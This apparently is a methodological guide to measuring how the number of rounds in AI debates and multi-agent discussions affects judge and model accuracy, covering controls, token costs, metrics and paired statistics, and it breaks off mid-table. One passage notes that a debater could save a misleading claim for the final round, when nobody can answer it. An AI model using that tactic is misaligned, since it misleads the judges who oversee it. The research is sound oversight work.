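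A token limit per turn that is too low can make the experiment fail. In *The Cost of Consensus*, 350 tokens were enough for maths problems, but some models failed to answer a set of difficult knowledge questions in the required format until the limit was raised to 1,024.

### Units of length

Rounds are a natural unit for designing the experiment because the theory's predictions are about rounds and the evaluator controls them exactly. But they are poor for comparing studies, since a round can have 100 words or 1,000, and some studies count the first answers, which the models write separately, as a round. For example, the 14 rounds in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) include only 13 exchanges of messages.

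Token counts measure how much the judge has to read and what the exchange costs. The evaluator should count the tokens that models actually produce, which may be far fewer than the limit allows. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, rebuttals used about 85% of their limit and closings only about 15%. However, a token count does not distinguish a new objection from a repeated one.

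Counting new claims comes closest to measuring what an extra round is supposed to add. Suppose two debates both run for six rounds and 1,800 words. In one, each speech makes a new point, for twelve in all. In the other, the debaters make four points in the first two rounds and repeat them until the end. The debates are equally long in rounds and tokens, but the second effectively stopped after round two. However, a person or a model has to decide which claims are new, and readers will disagree. It therefore makes sense to set the length in rounds, record the tokens, and count new claims in at least a sample of transcripts.

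### Cutting one debate or running several

*Prefix judging* is the less compute-intensive way to vary length. The evaluator runs one long debate, cuts the transcript after round 1, round 2 and so on, and asks a fresh copy of the judge for a verdict on each version. Because all the verdicts concern the same debate, differences between debates can't obscure the effect of length.

A transcript cut short differs from a real short debate because the debaters were writing for a longer one. Under the prompts in Kenton and colleagues (2024), debaters must not summarize "because more debate rounds will follow". They must present an opening case in round one, attack the opponent in round two and reply to the opponent's criticisms in round three. A transcript cut after round two therefore contains an attack from each debater but no reply to either. The debaters may also have saved good evidence for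 later. Either effect makes the cut transcripts look worse than real short debates, and extra rounds look more useful than they are.

The alternative is to run separate debates of one, three, six and twelve rounds and tell the participants the length. Each is then a fair sample of debates of that length. But the arguments differ between lengths, which adds noise, and debaters also plan differently. A debater who knows that round six is the last can save a misleading claim for it, because nobody can answer it. Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from this pacing rather than the number of rounds.

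One compromise is to tell the debaters that the debate may end after any round, give them the same instructions throughout, and then cut the transcripts to shorter lengths. This removes most of the reason to save arguments for later rounds. Researchers can use a smaller set of separate debates with a known length to check whether the cut transcripts are representative.

Letting the judge decide when to stop is a bad way to measure how a debate's length affects accuracy, because judges will tend to stop early on easy questions and continue on hard ones. Long debates would then show lower accuracy even if every extra round helped. Michael and colleagues let human judges decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each further round, equal to about the difference between ending 80% and 83% sure of the right answer. Letting the judge decide may still be a good way to use debate in practice.

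### Controls

Accuracy can change with depth for reasons other than the exchange of arguments. The judge gets more text, the models get more time to think, and someone has signalled disagreement. Each of these needs its own control, run at every depth the evaluator tests. The controls also need to start from the same initial answer, as Elasky and colleagues' did, because otherwise a difference between conditions might only reflect a luckier first attempt.

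One control keeps the total number of tokens equal but removes the opponent. In judged debate, this is consultancy with twice the word limit. Khan and colleagues gave consultants 300 words a turn and debaters 150, so that both transcripts came to 900 words. If a judge does equally well with both, the opponent has added nothing beyond more text. In peer discussion, the usual control is a majority vote among independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares three models discussing for three rounds with nine separate answers from one model, since both require nine responses. This control is hard to beat. *PACE* (2026) lists several recent audits in which a single model or a vote did at least as well as peer discussion at equal budgets.

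**Independent re-answering.** Models sometimes correct themselves when asked to think again. *The Cost of Consensus* controls for this by having each model revise its own answer without seeing the others' answers. Only the improvement beyond this control comes from reading the other answers. The judge needs a similar check, because it may also change its answer when shown the question repeatedly without a transcript. How often it does so is the baseline for the curve.

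*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced *double consultancy*, in which two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge reads both sides, as in a debate, but neither model rebuts the other. This control is especially useful for studying depth because a one-round debate with simultaneous opening statements is the same as a one-round double consultancy. The two curves should therefore start at the same point, and any later gap measures what rebuttal adds, provided the same model argues in both conditions. Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants separately from their debaters, so their comparison also includes a difference in training.

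Elasky and colleagues instead had two consultants each choose and defend their own answer, so the two could agree. This design tests whether debate's advantage comes from the extra computation, but is less suited to isolating the effect of rebuttal.

**Opponents' verdicts without their reasons.** A judge may follow the critic because the critic is usually right, without weighing the argument. To test this, the evaluator can show the judge only whether the critic agrees with the solution. If the judge is just as accurate as with the full critique, it was using the critic's vote. In peer discussion, the same test would show each model the others' final answers without their explanations. This control makes sense only if the models choose their positions, because disagreement carries no information when the experimenter has assigned one debater to each answer.

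### What extra rounds cost

Long debates use many tokens mainly because the debaters reread the transcript. Suppose two debaters each write *w* tokens per round for *r* rounds, both writing at the same time. Before writing in round *k*, each debater reads the *k* − 1 earlier rounds, which contain 2*w*(*k* − 1) tokens. Together they read 4*w*(*k* − 1) tokens in that round, and 2*wr*(*r* − 1) over the whole debate. The number of tokens read therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds, while the number written, 2*wr*, grows linearly.

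| Tokens at *w* = 150 | Formula | 3 rounds | 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters write | 2*wr* | 900 | 3,600 |
| Debaters read of earlier argument | 2*wr*(*r* − 1) | 1,800 | 39,600 |
| Judge reads, one verdict at the end | 2*wr* | 900 | 3,600 |
| Judge reads, one verdict after each round | *wr*(*r* + 1) | 1,800 | 23,400 |

Four times as many rounds thus require 22 times as much reading by the debaters. A budget that counts only what models write would miss most of this. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) criticizes existing budgeting methods for leaving out the text of other models, even though each added model gives the rest more to read. This reading also makes "equal tokens" ambiguous as a control, since models that answer independently and then vote don't read each other's arguments. The evaluator should report tokens written and tokens read separately.

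The formula leaves out instructions, private reasoning and any source text. The stories in Khan and colleagues' debates had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. If both debaters reread a story of that length before every turn, this adds 168,000 tokens over twelve rounds, more than four times as many as rereading the earlier arguments. Rereading the arguments would use more tokens than rereading the story only after about 48 rounds.

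Showing the models only the previous round reduces the number of tokens they read. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) calculates the token use of peer discussion on this basis. For two models and *w* = 150, reading falls to 4*w*(*r* − 1) tokens, or 6,600 over twelve rounds. But models that can't see earlier rounds may repeat or contradict themselves only because the earlier text is missing, so an evaluator who wants to measure such decay has to show them the full transcript.

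Cutting one long debate also takes fewer tokens than running many. To get a verdict at every depth from one to twelve rounds, the debaters would write 23,400 tokens and read 171,600 in separate debates, compared with 3,600 and 39,600 in a single debate cut at each round. The judge reads the same amount either way. A separate three-round debate, run to check the cut version against a real short one, adds only 900 tokens of writing and 1,800 of reading by the debaters.

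## Measuring the judge's accuracy after each round

Prefix judging turns one long debate into a series of verdicts. To find out whether those verdicts get better or worse, the evaluator takes each question and

1. asks the judge for a verdict before showing it any of the debate,
2. asks for another verdict on the transcript as it stood after each round,
3. repeats every request with the two answers in the opposite order, and
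4. counts how many verdicts turn from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, between one length and another.

### Collecting the verdicts

If a judge scores 80% after round one, we need its accuracy from before the debate to know whether the debate helped or hurt. On questions where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that their strongest judge, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone, a drop that would not show up in measurements that began after round one.

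The judge has to be a fresh copy each time because a judge that can see its earlier verdicts may stick to them, which would make the curve look flatter than it is. The instructions also have to be identical at every length. Elasky and colleagues removed some passages from one judge's prompt, including a warning that the proposer's defence of its own answer is biased. The judge's score (macro-F1, defined below) rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate. If the wording changed between round two and round six, the resulting change in score could easily look like an effect of depth.

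The alternative is a single judge that follows the debate and takes notes. *Debatrix* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes such a judge, built for long debates between people. The judge analyses one speech at a time, using its own notes on the earlier speeches instead of rereading them. On 22 competition debates averaging 15,000 tokens, it named a winning team 52% of the time, compared with 36% for a version that reread the original speeches. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because four teams took part in each debate and most debates had two winners, so a random pick would have been right 43% of the time. Always naming the team that opened for the opposition would have been right 73% of the time.

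A note-taking judge also makes decay harder to measure. If its verdict is wrong after round six, the cause may be a bad note from round two rather than anything in the later rounds. Fresh copies of the judge are the better default, unless the judge will take notes in actual use.

Swapping the answers matters more in debate than in other formats, since Kenton and colleagues found that judges in debates more strongly favoured the answer in one position. The swap is needed even when the judge is confident, because Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, was more than 98% confident in its verdict but reversed it after a swap.

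Kenton and colleagues averaged the results from the two answer orders before calculating margins of error, because the two results for a question aren't independent. Each question then scores 0, ½ or 1 at each length. If the share of questions that score ½ grows with length, the judge is relying more on the position of the answers and less on the arguments, and accuracy will move towards 50%.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient

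*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are right. It is easy to interpret when the experimenter assigns the answers, but misleading when the judge accepts or rejects a proposer's answers and most of them are right.

Suppose the judge accepts *a* of the right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* of the wrong answers and rejects *d*. Accuracy is (*a* + *d*) divided by the total number of answers. The *F1 score* for right answers is 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), which is high only if the judge accepts most of the right answers and most of what it accepts is right. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2*d*/(2*d* + *b* + *c*). *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the two scores, so wrong answers count as much as right ones even if they are rare.

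The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. If the judge gives the same verdict every time, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result is set to 0 by convention.

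| Judge | Share of answers that are right | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 84% | 84% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Accepts 74 of 84 right answers, rejects 10 of 16 wrong ones | 84% | 84% | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Accepts everything | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rules correctly on 90% of right and 90% of wrong answers | 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
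| Rules correctly on 90% of right and 90% of wrong answers | 90% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.62 |

The top two judges have the same accuracy, even though one of them is useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore chose macro-F1, since a judge in consultancy tends to agree with the proposer.

Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because it can rise when the judge is no better at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. If a judge that used to accept everything starts deciding at random, macro-F1 rises from 0.33 to 0.50, while MCC stays at 0. A long debate could cause this change by making the judge less likely to accept any debater's claims.

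In the last two rows, the judge is equally good at recognizing right and wrong answers, but macro-F1 and MCC both fall because fewer of the answers are wrong. This can happen whenever the proposer may correct its answer between rounds. If half of its answers are right after round one and 90% are right after round six, MCC falls from 0.80 to 0.62 and the judge seems to have got worse. The evaluator can avoid this problem by also reporting the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected at each depth, since neither depends on the proportion of answers that are right.

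### Comparing two lengths on the same questions

Suppose a judge rules on 400 debates after round two and again after round six, and its accuracy falls from 84% to 78%.

| | Right after round 6 | Wrong after round 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right after round 2** | 296 | 40 | 336 |
| **Wrong after round 2** | 16 | 48 | 64 |
| **Total** | 312 | 88 | 400 |

The usual test for a difference between two percentages treats them as if they came from two separate sets of 400 questions. It divides the difference by its standard error, using the average accuracy of 81%:

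*z* = (0.84 − 0.78) / √(0.81 × 0.19 × 2/400) ≈ 2.2

If depth made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time.

But the questions are the same, and 344 of them got equally good verdicts at both lengths. *McNemar's test* uses only the other 56. If depth made no difference, a changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, so there should be about 28 of each. In fact the judge lost 40 right verdicts and gained 16:

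*z* = (40 − 16) / √(40 + 16) ≈ 3.2

Chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.1% of the time. The paired test also gives a narrower range for the size of the fall, from 2.4 to 9.6 percentage points instead of 0.6 to 11.4.

The choice between a paired and an unpaired test can decide the result when an evaluator compares many lengths. Comparing round one with each of rounds two to six gives five chances to find a spurious effect. Under *Holm's correction*, which Elasky and colleagues and Carro and colleagues use, the smallest of the five p-values must be below 1%, the next below 1.25%, and so on up to 5%. In the example, only the paired result passes.

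*z* also depends on the counts, not just the two percentages. If the judge had lost 60 verdicts and gained 36, accuracy would have fallen by the same six points, but *z* would be about 2.4. A judge that samples its answers at random will also change some verdicts when it reads an identical transcript twice. To measure this, the evaluator can give the same version to two fresh copies of the judge and count how often they disagree. A majority vote among several copies would reduce this noise but also change the judge. Taking the majority of three votes made Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge about four points more accurate in debates.

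McNemar's test works for counts of right and wrong verdicts. The paired bootstrap that Elasky and colleagues used is better suited to macro-F1, MCC or questions scored ½. They drew a random sample of questions, with some repeated and others left out, calculated macro-F1 for both conditions on that sample, and recorded the difference. They repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the differences as the margin of error.

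Before collecting any verdicts, the evaluator should work out how small a change in accuracy the experiment could detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the 5% significance level, the number of questions needed is roughly 7.8 times the share of verdicts that change, divided by the square of the change in accuracy. If 14% of verdicts change, as in the example, detecting a six-point fall takes about 300 questions and detecting a three-point fall takes about 1,200. With 400 questions, the experiment could easily miss a change smaller than five points.

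### Debates of up to six rounds

Khan and colleagues ran one of the few judged experiments that went beyond three rounds. GPT-4-Turbo debaters argued for up to six rounds on 400 QuALITY questions, choosing the most persuasive of 16 candidate arguments each time. Weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after round two. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate as a judge, and the best results came after one or two rounds. The models date from 2023, so current judges may not show the same pattern, but it is worth checking for.

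GPT-3.5-Turbo also had the strongest bias towards one answer position in a separate test on 47 of the questions. The longer transcripts may have misled it, or it may have failed to follow the arguments and chosen an answer by its position. Measuring the share of verdicts that depend on the order of the answers after each round would distinguish these explanations.

The judge became more accurate with more rounds of consultancy, even though right and wrong consultants both became less persuasive. Accuracy is averaged over the two groups, so it rises if the wrong consultants lose more persuasiveness than the right ones. For example, if the judge at first believes 90% of right consultants and 80% of wrong ones, accuracy is 55%. If it later believes 85% and 65%, accuracy is 60%. Khan and colleagues suspect that the judge became less deferential as it asked more questions. The judge asked a question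 in every round of consultancy but none in the debates, so comparing the two curves doesn't isolate the effect of an opponent.

Khan and colleagues suggest that debate did not improve because the debater arguing for the wrong answer became more persuasive as the rounds went on. They blame the correct debater's choice of quotations, which was a factor in 67% of the debates that their human judges got wrong. Some correct debaters repeated quotations from earlier rounds when a decisive passage was still available.

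But another measurement in the same paper suggests the opposite. To choose among the 16 candidates, a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo estimated how likely each was to persuade the judge. This estimated probability fell from round to round for debaters arguing for the wrong answer and rose for those arguing for the right one.

The two findings are compatible for at least three reasons. First, the probabilities came from GPT-4-Turbo, whose accuracy held up, while the decline was among weaker judges. A wrong debater may well have become less persuasive to GPT-4-Turbo and more persuasive to the weaker judges. Second, a probability can fall without changing any verdict. If a wrong debater's chance of winning drops from 30% to 15%, the judge rules against it either way. Third, the probabilities describe all 16 candidates, but the judge reads only the best one. The wrong side's candidates varied more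 in quality, so the best of them could remain persuasive while the average got worse.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in the selection step compared each candidate with a dummy argument, whereas the judge read the opponent's actual reply. To find out whether debaters defending the wrong answer become more persuasive over the debate, an evaluator should therefore record the judge's own probability, as well as its verdict, on the transcript cut off after each round.

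### One turn against three

Kenton and colleagues reduced both debate and consultancy from three turns to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their study covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, so the result doesn't depend on texts hidden from the judge. They call the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method.

Their transcripts suggest why the extra turns did not help. They read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. Another rebuttal is unlikely to help a judge that didn't use the one it already had. This failure would be hard to see from the accuracy curve alone, which would be flat whether the rebuttals were useless or the judge ignored good ones.

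### Removing the rebuttals

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a version in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's first message. In the three pairings of debater and judge where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of the questions. The critic's first message accounted for the whole improvement over consultancy.

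In those pairings, debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points, though one gain shrank to 7 points with the simpler judge prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. These judges had a critic that was better than they were at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they also did their own checking. Reviewers found such checking in at least 91% of a sample of correct verdicts from full debates.

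In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. One of the judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after a debate. The critic's opinion apparently led it to skip this check. Debate raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in one of these pairings and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of about three to five points, so Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the true effect was zero.

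They also replaced one of the judges with a stronger model that read the same transcripts. Macro-F1 hardly changed in debate (0.83 to 0.84) but rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy, so debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to 3. The benefit debate seems to provide therefore depends heavily on how good the judge is without it. This is another reason to include the judge's verdict before the exchange when plotting accuracy over rounds, and to keep the same judge throughout.

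The evaluator should count changed verdicts in each direction, because corrections and new mistakes can cancel out in the accuracy figures. Adding the rebuttals changed 132 of the weakest judge's 988 verdicts but reduced its error rate by only 0.2 points, so about 67 of the changes must have corrected a mistake and about 65 must have introduced one.

But 104 of the changes were from rejecting the proposer's answer to accepting it, and only 28 went the other way. McNemar's formula gives *z* ≈ 6.6, so the imbalance is not due to chance. The rebuttals made the judge much more likely to accept the proposer's answer, while its average accuracy stayed the same. Training on these verdicts would therefore reward more of the proposer's wrong answers.

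When rebuttals turn a right verdict into a wrong one, the judge's written reasoning can show how. Elasky and colleagues looked at coding debates in which the judge accepted the solution after the opening but rejected it after the full debate, even though the proposer and critic both considered it correct. The judge tended to invent a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overrule both debaters. The researchers suspected that the sceptical instructions in the judge's prompt encouraged this.

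#### A second consultant

Elasky and colleagues ran their test with two consultants to control for the extra computation that debate uses. They did this for two pairings, both on coding problems, and call the results preliminary.

| Judge | One consultant (macro-F1) | Two consultants (macro-F1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +0.021, not significant |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −0.056, significant |

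These differences compare two consultants with one, not with debate. For the stronger judge, debate scored 0.83 on nearly the same questions, compared with 0.72 for two consultants, so extra computation alone probably doesn't explain debate's gain. The weaker judge's result is less relevant here because debate did not help that judge. It does show that more text in favour of an answer can make verdicts worse, even when nobody is deliberately arguing for a wrong answer.

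Neither comparison tested more than two rounds. A judge could get everything it needs from a critic's opening in round one and still lose accuracy at round eight.

### Judges that start with an opinion

Carro and colleagues show how much a judge's verdict before the debate can change the interpretation of the results. Their debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides for three rounds. Each judge chose an answer before reading the debate and again afterwards.

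| Judge | Before the debate | After three rounds | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started almost level, then GPT-5.2 rose and Claude fell, although Claude's fall was not statistically significant. An evaluator who saw only the later verdicts might have concluded that GPT-5.2 knew more about the subject.

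Gemma-3-4B is a more serious case. It answered 72% of the questions correctly on its own, but its accuracy fell to close to 50% after the debate. The final accuracy alone would normally suggest that the model hadn't understood the debaters. The first and last verdicts can't show whether the drop happened in the opening round or built up over all three. Prefix judging on the same transcripts could show which, with only two more verdicts per debate and order.

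In another condition, Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to hold either a correct or an incorrect general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed after it read both sides, going from 52.3% to 50.8%. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the incorrect one, so if anything, its answers matched the belief it started with more often after the debate.

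Random changes of mind would have produced the opposite pattern. They would lower the accuracy of a judge that is nearly always right, since most of the verdicts it could change are correct, and raise the accuracy of one that is nearly always wrong. That pattern did appear in consultancy, where accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the correct belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the incorrect one. Some of this was probably persuasion, since half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer, but random changes would look similar.

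Not every judge became more attached to its starting view. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with an incorrect belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. An evaluator should therefore plot separate curves for the questions the judge initially got right and those it got wrong, and compare both with how its accuracy changes when it answers again without a debate.

### When the judge gives a score

Some judges grade a piece of work instead of choosing between two answers. *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used debate to grade school essays. An advocate describes an essay's strengths on one trait, such as organization, a skeptic describes its weaknesses, and a judge gives a score. The judge's agreement with human raters was measured by *quadratic weighted kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. A two-point difference counts four times as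 heavily as a one-point difference.

A second round of argument made agreement much worse on most traits. When the advocate went first, agreement fell in eight of ten comparisons across two sets of essays.

| Trait and essay set | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Organization, set 7 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Style, set 7 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Ideas, set 7 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Word choice, set 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
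| Sentence fluency, set 8 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Conventions, set 8 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

A second round reduced agreement in all ten comparisons in which the judge read one exchange opened by the advocate and another opened by the skeptic. Keramati and colleagues suggest that this happened because longer debates become wordy, drift from the rubric and contain contradictions, but they did not test these explanations. They ran each configuration only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise, though the largest drops are less likely to be.

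Weighted kappa also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. The judge may have lost the ability to tell good essays from bad ones, or it may still rank them as well as before but score them all more harshly after hearing more criticism. The second failure would be much easier to fix, by adding a constant to every score. To separate the two, an evaluator can report, at each depth, the average difference from the human scores and the correlation with them, which doesn't change if all the judge's scores fall by the same amount.

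## Measuring how the models' own answers change from round to round

A peer discussion has no judge, so the evaluator measures the accuracy of the models' own answers. As with a judge's verdicts, corrections and new mistakes can cancel out in the overall accuracy, so the evaluator has to keep every model's answer from every round and count separately the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

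### What to log

The log should start with the answer each model gives before reading the others'. This matters most when models speak in turn, because then only the first speaker answers independently. In one discussion from *When Order Matters*, two copies of a weaker model spoke before a stronger one. They were discussing how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the metal part that locks a gear to a shaft. Alone, the stronger model had correctly answered that the dimensions depend on the shaft's diameter. In the discussion, it adopted the weaker models' wrong answer in its first turn and never mentioned its own, so a log of the discussion alone would not show that a correct answer had been lost.

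Outputs without a readable answer need their own category. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten copies of Ministral-3-8B discussed MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Under a 350-token limit, which proved too low, 15% of their answers were unreadable in the first round, 54% in the second and 82% in the third. An evaluator who marked these as wrong would think that the discussion had led the models to abandon correct answers. Under a higher limit, every answer was readable, and the group's final accuracy was 62% instead of 41%.

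Suppose five models answer 200 questions, which makes 1,000 answers per round.

| | Right after the next round | Wrong after the next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right now** | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| **Wrong now** | 45 | 255 | 300 |
| **Total** | 675 | 325 | 1,000 |

The models changed 70 of their 700 correct answers to wrong ones, so the *loss rate* *a* is 10%. They corrected 45 of their 300 wrong answers, so the *correction rate* *b* is 15%.

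### Two rates and a resting point

Let *p*(*t*) be the share of answers that are right after round *t*. The right answers after the next round are those the models kept plus those they corrected:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*)(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*(*t*))*b*

Accuracy stops changing when losses equal corrections, so that *pa* = (1 − *p*)*b*. Solving for *p* gives the resting point, *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.15/0.25, or 60%, in the example. Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and the resting point by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75.

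| Accuracy at the start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 54.4% | 56.8% | 59.0% |

The same models, changing their answers at the same rates, become less accurate from one starting point and more accurate from the other. The stronger group declines even though *b* is larger than *a*, because it has more correct answers to lose. Two studies can therefore report opposite effects of discussion just because one used easier questions.

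The resting point is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If the true rates were 12% and 12%, the resting point would be 50%, and if they were 8% and 18%, it would be 69%. Answers to the same question also tend to change together, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole questions rather than single answers.

*The Cost of Consensus* includes both rates for three small models on MMLU-Hard and on GSM-Hard, a set of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. The resting points below follow from the rates in the last round.

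| Model and questions | *a* | *b* | Resting point | Average accuracy of one model after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |
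| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |

After reading each other's answers twice, three of the six groups were already within two percentage points of their resting point. Qwen on GSM-Hard was still far below its resting point, and the formula predicts that it will reach about 60% after one more round and eventually 73%.

That last figure is probably too high. Only 64.5% of the questions had a right answer from at least one of the ten copies, down from 66.3% a round earlier. To reach 73%, the models would have to solve problems that none of them had right. Correction rates also tend to fall because the models correct the easy mistakes first. Suppose that 100 of the 300 wrong answers in the earlier example have a 40% chance of correction per round and the other 200 have a 2.5% chance. The overall rate is 15% in the first round but only about 11% in the next, although no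 model has changed its behaviour. The evaluator should therefore estimate both rates separately for each round.

### The claim that discussion changes nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that discussion alone does not change a model's expected accuracy. In their theory, a model gives each possible answer a weight that represents its belief in that answer, and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. After reading a round of answers, including its own, the model adds one unit to each answer's weight for every model that gave that answer.

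Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, giving each a 60% chance of being right. Each copy then adds the group's five answers to its weights. On average, three of the five are right, so the weight on the right answer becomes 3 + 3 out of a total of 10, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the probability rises to 8/10, and if only one is right, it falls to 4/10. The groups' probabilities drift apart, but the average over many groups stays at 60%. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*. In terms of the two rates, every question starts at its own resting point.

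The proof assumes that models respond only to how many peers gave each answer, not to the quality of their reasons. It also assumes that a model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it reads, including itself. This holds for identical copies that all read each other. For mixed groups, Choi and colleagues prove a similar result about a group-wide measure instead of each model's own belief.

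The theorem concerns the accuracy of individual models, and a majority vote can still be more accurate than any of them. But voting works best when the models make errors independently, which they no longer do after reading each other's answers. Choi and colleagues tested five copies of two models on seven benchmarks, and the majority vote was most accurate before any discussion.

| Average accuracy of the vote | No discussion | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
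|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

The paper describes the accuracy of individual models as roughly flat across rounds, as the theorem predicts. Qwen's results on simple arithmetic are hard to reconcile with this. A single answer was right 81% of the time, but the group's vote after three rounds was right only 67% of the time. Individual accuracy could have stayed near 81% only if two of the five copies were right on practically every question the group got wrong. The martingale is better treated as a null hypothesis, which the evaluator can reject if the number of right answers that become wrong differs from the number of wrong answers that become right by more than chance would explain.

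Choi and colleagues also tried an artificial rule under which a model that had once given the right answer kept it for good. This sets *a* to zero, so with a constant *b* the formula would predict a steady climb towards 100%. Qwen's vote on formal logic reached 65.9% after two rounds, 67.5% after three and 68.3% after five. Ordinary discussion scored about 50%, so losing correct answers was a large part of the problem. But even without those losses, the models corrected few additional answers after the second round.

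### Models that check what they read

The assumption that models ignore reasons is the obvious one to attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, keep the rest of the theory but let each model also add some weight based on its own check of the arguments. If this check favours the right answer more than the model's current belief does, expected accuracy rises. The gain in one round is

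advantage of the check / (total weight so far + weight added this round)

In the example with five copies, suppose the check adds one unit of weight in each round and puts 80% of it on the right answer. The model's belief in that answer was 60%, so the advantage is 0.2. The total weight before the round is 5, and the round adds 6, so the gain is 0.2/11, or 1.8 percentage points. If the advantage stays the same, the second round adds 1.2 points and the third 0.9, because new evidence counts for less as the total weight grows. If the check favours wrong answers, the advantage is negative and the same formula gives a decline.

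Meanwhile, the vote becomes less useful as the models' answers become more alike. If *ρ* is the correlation between the answers of *N* models, the group is equivalent to roughly *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent models. Five models count as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5 and only 1.2 at 0.8. Together, the two effects can make a group improve at first and then get worse. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern on three of four sets of competition maths problems.

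They also trained models to check solutions better. A model received two of its own conflicting solutions to a problem and earned a reward if its next answer was right. Averaged over the four sets, the accuracy of five copies of Qwen3-8B with this training rose from 56.7% before discussion to 61.6% after one round. Accuracy for copies trained only to solve problems alone fell from 54.2% to 53.6%. The neutral result therefore seems to come from models being poor at checking each other's work, which training can change, rather than from discussion itself.

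### Groups of mixed ability

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tests whether a stronger model improves its weaker peers' answers, using groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini (the strongest), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (the weakest). Estornell and Liu had argued on theoretical grounds in 2024 that a mix of abilities should help. The benchmarks were CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The table compares the majority vote before discussion with the vote after two rounds.

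| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
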